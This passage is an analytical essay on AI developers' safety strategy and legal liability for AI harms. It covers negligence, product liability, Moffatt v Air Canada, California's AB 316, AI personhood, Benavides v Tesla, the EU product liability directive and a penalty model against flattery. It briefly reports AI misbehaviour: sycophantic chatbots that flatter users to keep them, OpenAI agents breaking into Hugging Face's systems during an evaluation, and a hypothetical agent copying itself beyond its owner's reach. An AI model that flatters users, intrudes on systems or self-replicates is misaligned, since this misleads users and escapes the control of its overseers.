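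Amodei's case for Anthropic is similar but more ambitious, because he also hopes to change other developers through what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that the danger from AI depends on how people build it, so a careful company can make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company. Its safety methods spread when it publishes them, and its good practices attract staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

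There is some evidence that a developer can influence its competitors by example. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access and began doing so in October. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. OpenAI had other reasons to do this, including its security incidents and pressure from the White House, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain the decision. But Anthropic could not have set that example if it had left the industry.

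The race to the top works best for a company that is ahead, but a company that is ahead also speeds everyone else up, as Amodei acknowledges. So whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on whether its good influence outweighs the time lost to faster development, and nobody has measured either. Amodei thinks his company's record supports the strategy, but he is not a neutral judge. The founders of several competing laboratories can't all have been right in believing that AI would be safer in their hands than in someone else's.

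A careful company that stays in the race may well be better than a careless one in its place. This can justify taking part only while the company is more careful than whoever would replace it, and it doesn't justify every decision the company makes. In Bernard Williams's example, the chemist George is offered a weapons research job that would otherwise go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. If George took the job to slow the research, that reason couldn't justify speeding it up to keep the job.

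## How does the law assign responsibility, and can it change what is selected?

A company that cuts corners because its rivals do can still be held liable. In 1928 two American tugs lost their barges in a gale because neither had a working radio to pick up the storm warning. Their owner pointed out that hardly any tug company supplied radios. In 1932 the judge Learned Hand held the company liable anyway, because a whole industry can be careless. Courts hearing such claims mainly have to decide who pays, which is often easier than deciding who deserves blame.

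### What a claimant must prove

| Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Does it matter how careful the defendant was? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it, and this caused foreseeable harm | Yes |
| Product liability without fault | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Mostly not |
| Liability for an agent's acts | Someone acting for the defendant did wrong in that role | No |

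In 1947 Hand put the test for negligence as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a safety test costs $100,000, and skipping it leaves a 1% chance of $50 million in harm. The expected loss is $500,000, more than the test costs, so a company that skips the test is negligent.

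Negligence is judged by what a reasonable person would have done, even if the defendant could not have done it, so people can be liable without being to blame. In the English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. The court held her to the standard of a competent driver, although Lord Denning thought she was not morally at fault. He also noted that she was insured.

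Product liability depends even less on blame. If a candle explodes, the buyer need only show that it was defective and that it burned her. This rule is usually justified on the grounds that the manufacturer can reduce the danger more easily than its customers, and can spread the cost of accidents over everyone who buys a candle. Neither reason requires anyone to have done wrong, so a company can be liable even where philosophers find a responsibility gap. The parties can still dispute what counts as a defect, which is harder to say for a chatbot than for a candle. American courts have also long disagreed about whether software is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead.

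Under the third route, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work, however carefully it chose those employees. This rule fits AI awkwardly because a machine isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a legal wrong for which its employer would be liable. A court can avoid the problem by treating whatever the machine produces as the company's own act.

### "The AI did it"

A Canadian tribunal did this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the chatbot also linked to a page on the site that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

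Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts, but it held Air Canada liable without needing to find out why the chatbot was wrong or who at the company might have noticed.

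California has since written a similar answer into its civil code. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), explains that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness to machines that behave unpredictably.

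The law only partly solves that problem, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. A developer can no longer argue that the AI acted on its own, but can still use the stronger defense that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. In a letter urging the governor to sign the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) described it as clarifying what even its opponents thought the law should be. The law firm Baker Botts likewise thinks courts would probably have reached the same conclusion without it.

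### Should an AI system be a legal person?

Legislators could instead make some AI systems legal persons, the idea that the tribunal found remarkable. Legal personhood doesn't require a mind. Companies have it, and in 2017 New Zealand gave it to a river. That same year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. A victim could then sue one defendant with its own fund or insurance, instead of working out which developer, operator or user was at fault. This would help most with an agent that had copied itself so often that nobody could find its owner. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also argue on safety grounds that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have something to lose, and so a reason to keep the peace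 with people.

More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the European idea of electronic persons in 2018. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and two lawyers had already warned that companies could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. A company could place its riskiest agent in a legal person with hardly any assets, keep the profits and leave little for victims to recover. People have done this with ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man run over by a New York taxi found that its owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance.

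Supporters can reply that the law could require every electronic person to hold enough money or insurance to pay for harm it causes. But legislators can require the same of developers and operators without creating a new kind of defendant. Some American states have passed laws against AI personhood, beginning with Idaho in 2022, then North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to things such as animals and bodies of water, so worries about AI companies escaping liability were probably not the only motive.

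### Dividing the bill

Courts often have to divide liability between a machine's maker and the person using it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driving aid switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

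In *Benavides v. Tesla*, lawyers for the Benavides family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted fault and had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so a higher court may still change the result.

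The jury found both the inattentive driver, McGee, and the manufacturer at fault. But under Florida law each defendant normally pays only its own share, so the victims still depended on McGee for two-thirds of their compensation.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) would treat the victims in a case like *Benavides* differently, because it does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person when somebody else also contributed to the accident. The manufacturer would owe the victims full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. However, the directive provides only for compensation, not for punitive damages like the $200 million in *Benavides*.

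The directive replaces rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May changed the date from 9 December). A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product.

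The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If it complies but the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules prevent a company from winning merely because its product is too opaque for the claimant to prove her case.

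Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left them. They can't do so if the defect comes from software under their control, including updates, or from their failure to supply an update that safety required. So a company that keeps retraining its chatbot on users' ratings can't escape liability for a defect just by showing that the first version didn't have it.

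A manufacturer has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which is a stricter test than whether the company knew about it. OpenAI could hardly have used this defence for GPT-4o's sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy more than two years earlier. Member states may remove the defence, and Finland will continue to do without it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A Finnish court could therefore make a company pay for a defect that no one could have found at the time.

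The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Someone might therefore have a claim if a chatbot worsened their delusions. Moffatt would not, because he lost only money. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, contrasts the directive with the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells such an agent in Europe under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures people, but not if it loses their savings.

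Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and five with no visible progress. Germany's law followed in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) noted that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Januschewsky, who was about to test his own app with outside users, advised other small developers to act as if the law already applied. If a state is late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though courts should read existing national law in line with it where they can.

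### The proposal Europe dropped

A second directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, the Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the directive, and did so that October.

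The official reason for withdrawing the proposal was "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, criticised Europe's AI rules in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects had already looked poor. The withdrawal mostly hurts people whose losses the product directive leaves out, such as lost money. They must now prove their cases under national law without the help the proposal would have given them.

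The proposal had a serious loophole, however. An explanatory passage suggested it would not cover harm "caused by a human assessment" when the AI had only advised. A company might have avoided the new rules by having an employee approve whatever the AI recommended. According to Verfassungsblog, judges could have closed the loophole by considering how much the advice had shaped the decision.

Some lawmakers want to revive the proposal. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak told the European Parliament in October 2026, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Her centre-right opponent Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But that law mostly sets out what companies must do before any harm occurs, and it gives victims no right to compensation.

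Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes this as a growing concern after recent incidents with AI agents. The product directive would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during an evaluation, because the directive compensates only natural persons and gives manufacturers a defence if they have neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

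### The duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. But awareness alone may not be enough, judging by the trained doctors who accepted a chatbot's planted errors. Article 14 would not have applied to the targeting system used before the strike on Minab, because the AI Act excludes military uses.

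The duty doesn't apply to anything yet. It was to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law came into force six days earlier. The trade association Leaseurope (2026) lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

The delay also affects liability. Under the product directive, a court presumes a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 14 applies, a patient injured by a medical AI system could argue that the system broke such a rule because it provided poorly for oversight. Until then, she has to show the defect some other way.

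### Putting a price on a harmful trait

So far, liability has been a way to settle the bill after something goes wrong. It can also change which products survive. In the earlier example of three AI assistants, user retention rose by 1/3 for each full point of flattery, so flattery spread. Suppose that flattery harms people and that its maker has to pay. Let q be the chance that somebody detects the harm and attributes it to the product, and F the penalty per point of flattery when that happens. The expected cost per point is then q × F, and selection turns against flattery only if:

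q × F > 1/3

The penalty is measured in the same units as retention, so a penalty of 0.1 hurts a company as much as losing 10 of every 100 users. If the expected penalty is 1/2 per point of flattery, the average flattery score falls from 0.50 to about 0.49 in the first month instead of rising to 0.52.

Any penalty above 1/3 is enough if people detect and attribute every harm, but it must exceed about 3.3 if they catch only one in ten. The most flattering assistant scored 0.3 above the middle one and retained 10 more users per 100. If people catch one harm in ten, the penalty for the extra flattery must cost the company as much as losing all 100 users to cancel that advantage.

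Lawmakers can therefore make penalties heavier, as punitive damages do, or make harm easier to attribute. Tesla's total bill in *Benavides* was 5.7 times its share of the victims' losses. Juries don't calculate damages this way, but that multiple would be about right if injured people won such cases about one time in six. The European directive makes harm easier to attribute through disclosure and presumptions. If these raised the success rate from one in ten to one in three, the penalty needed would fall from 3.3 to 1. Records of each model's lineage could help in the same way.

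Delay weakens the law's effect on what companies select. A company sees its retention figures within weeks, but the verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash. A manager choosing between two versions of a chatbot may have left before anyone sues. Penalties for detected harm can also favour products whose harm is hard to detect, as in Lo and Zhao's model of alignment.

The formula also works only if the company can pay. A start-up with $5 million loses the same amount whether the judgment is for $5 million or $500 million, so raising the penalty above $5 million doesn't deter it further. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged more for riskier products. The directive lets member states compensate victims of insolvent companies through special funds, preferably without public money, but such a fund won't deter companies from taking risks unless riskier companies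 pay more into it.

Harm spread thinly across many people may never reach a court. The people who became slightly less satisfied with their friends after three weeks with a sycophantic assistant had no medically recognised injury, and few would hire a lawyer over it. But across hundreds of millions of users, the total harm could be large. A regulator that can fine a company for that total is better suited to this kind of harm than private claims are.

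Open-weight models pose another difficulty because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and makes it available commercially as the manufacturer, so a person who retrained an open model to exploit lonely people and sold it would be liable. But if the same person posted it anonymously for free, there might be nobody to sue.

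Companies also complain that liability helps foreign rivals. It need not do so within Europe, because the directive applies to everyone who sells there and lets victims sue the importer of a foreign product as well as its maker. But a chatbot that people reach directly from abroad may have no importer, and a rival that sells only outside Europe avoids the cost.

Too much liability can drive out useful products along with harmful traits, because companies pay for the harm they do but don't collect the full value of the good. In the 1980s, lawsuits led several American manufacturers to stop making childhood vaccines. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensates injured children without requiring proof of fault, paid for by a tax on each dose. A comparable fund for AI could protect victims, but a flat tax on every chatbot would not make safer ones cheaper to run.

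### Users as well as producers

Edward Lee would object that liability addresses only half of the process, since he thinks technology and its users shape each other. He therefore argues that educating the public may work as well as regulating companies. In one of his examples, businesses paid the maker of the mobile game Pokémon GO to place creatures near their premises to attract players. Lee thinks players who understood this would take a different view of the company's claim to carry no advertising. He also doubts that breaking up monopolies would help, since more competitors might produce new variants faster.

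His proposal fits the formula, because education could reduce the gain from a harmful trait, while liability raises its cost. If users learned to distrust flattery and its effect on retention fell from 1/3 to 1/6, the penalty needed at a detection rate of one in ten would fall from 3.3 to 1.7. Both kinds of pressure contributed to the decline of smoking among American adults, from about 42% in 1965 to fewer than 12% in 2022, after decades of health warnings, taxes, bans and lawsuits.

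Smokers can tell how much they smoke, but people who receive a flattering answer from an AI model tend to think it is a better answer, so they may not notice what they are supposed to resist. It is also easier to retrain a few models than to change the habits of a billion people.

Lee's best evidence against regulating producers is the failure of privacy laws, but those laws often allow a practice once the user agrees to it. Under the product directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so an injured user who clicked "accept" without reading the terms can still claim compensation.
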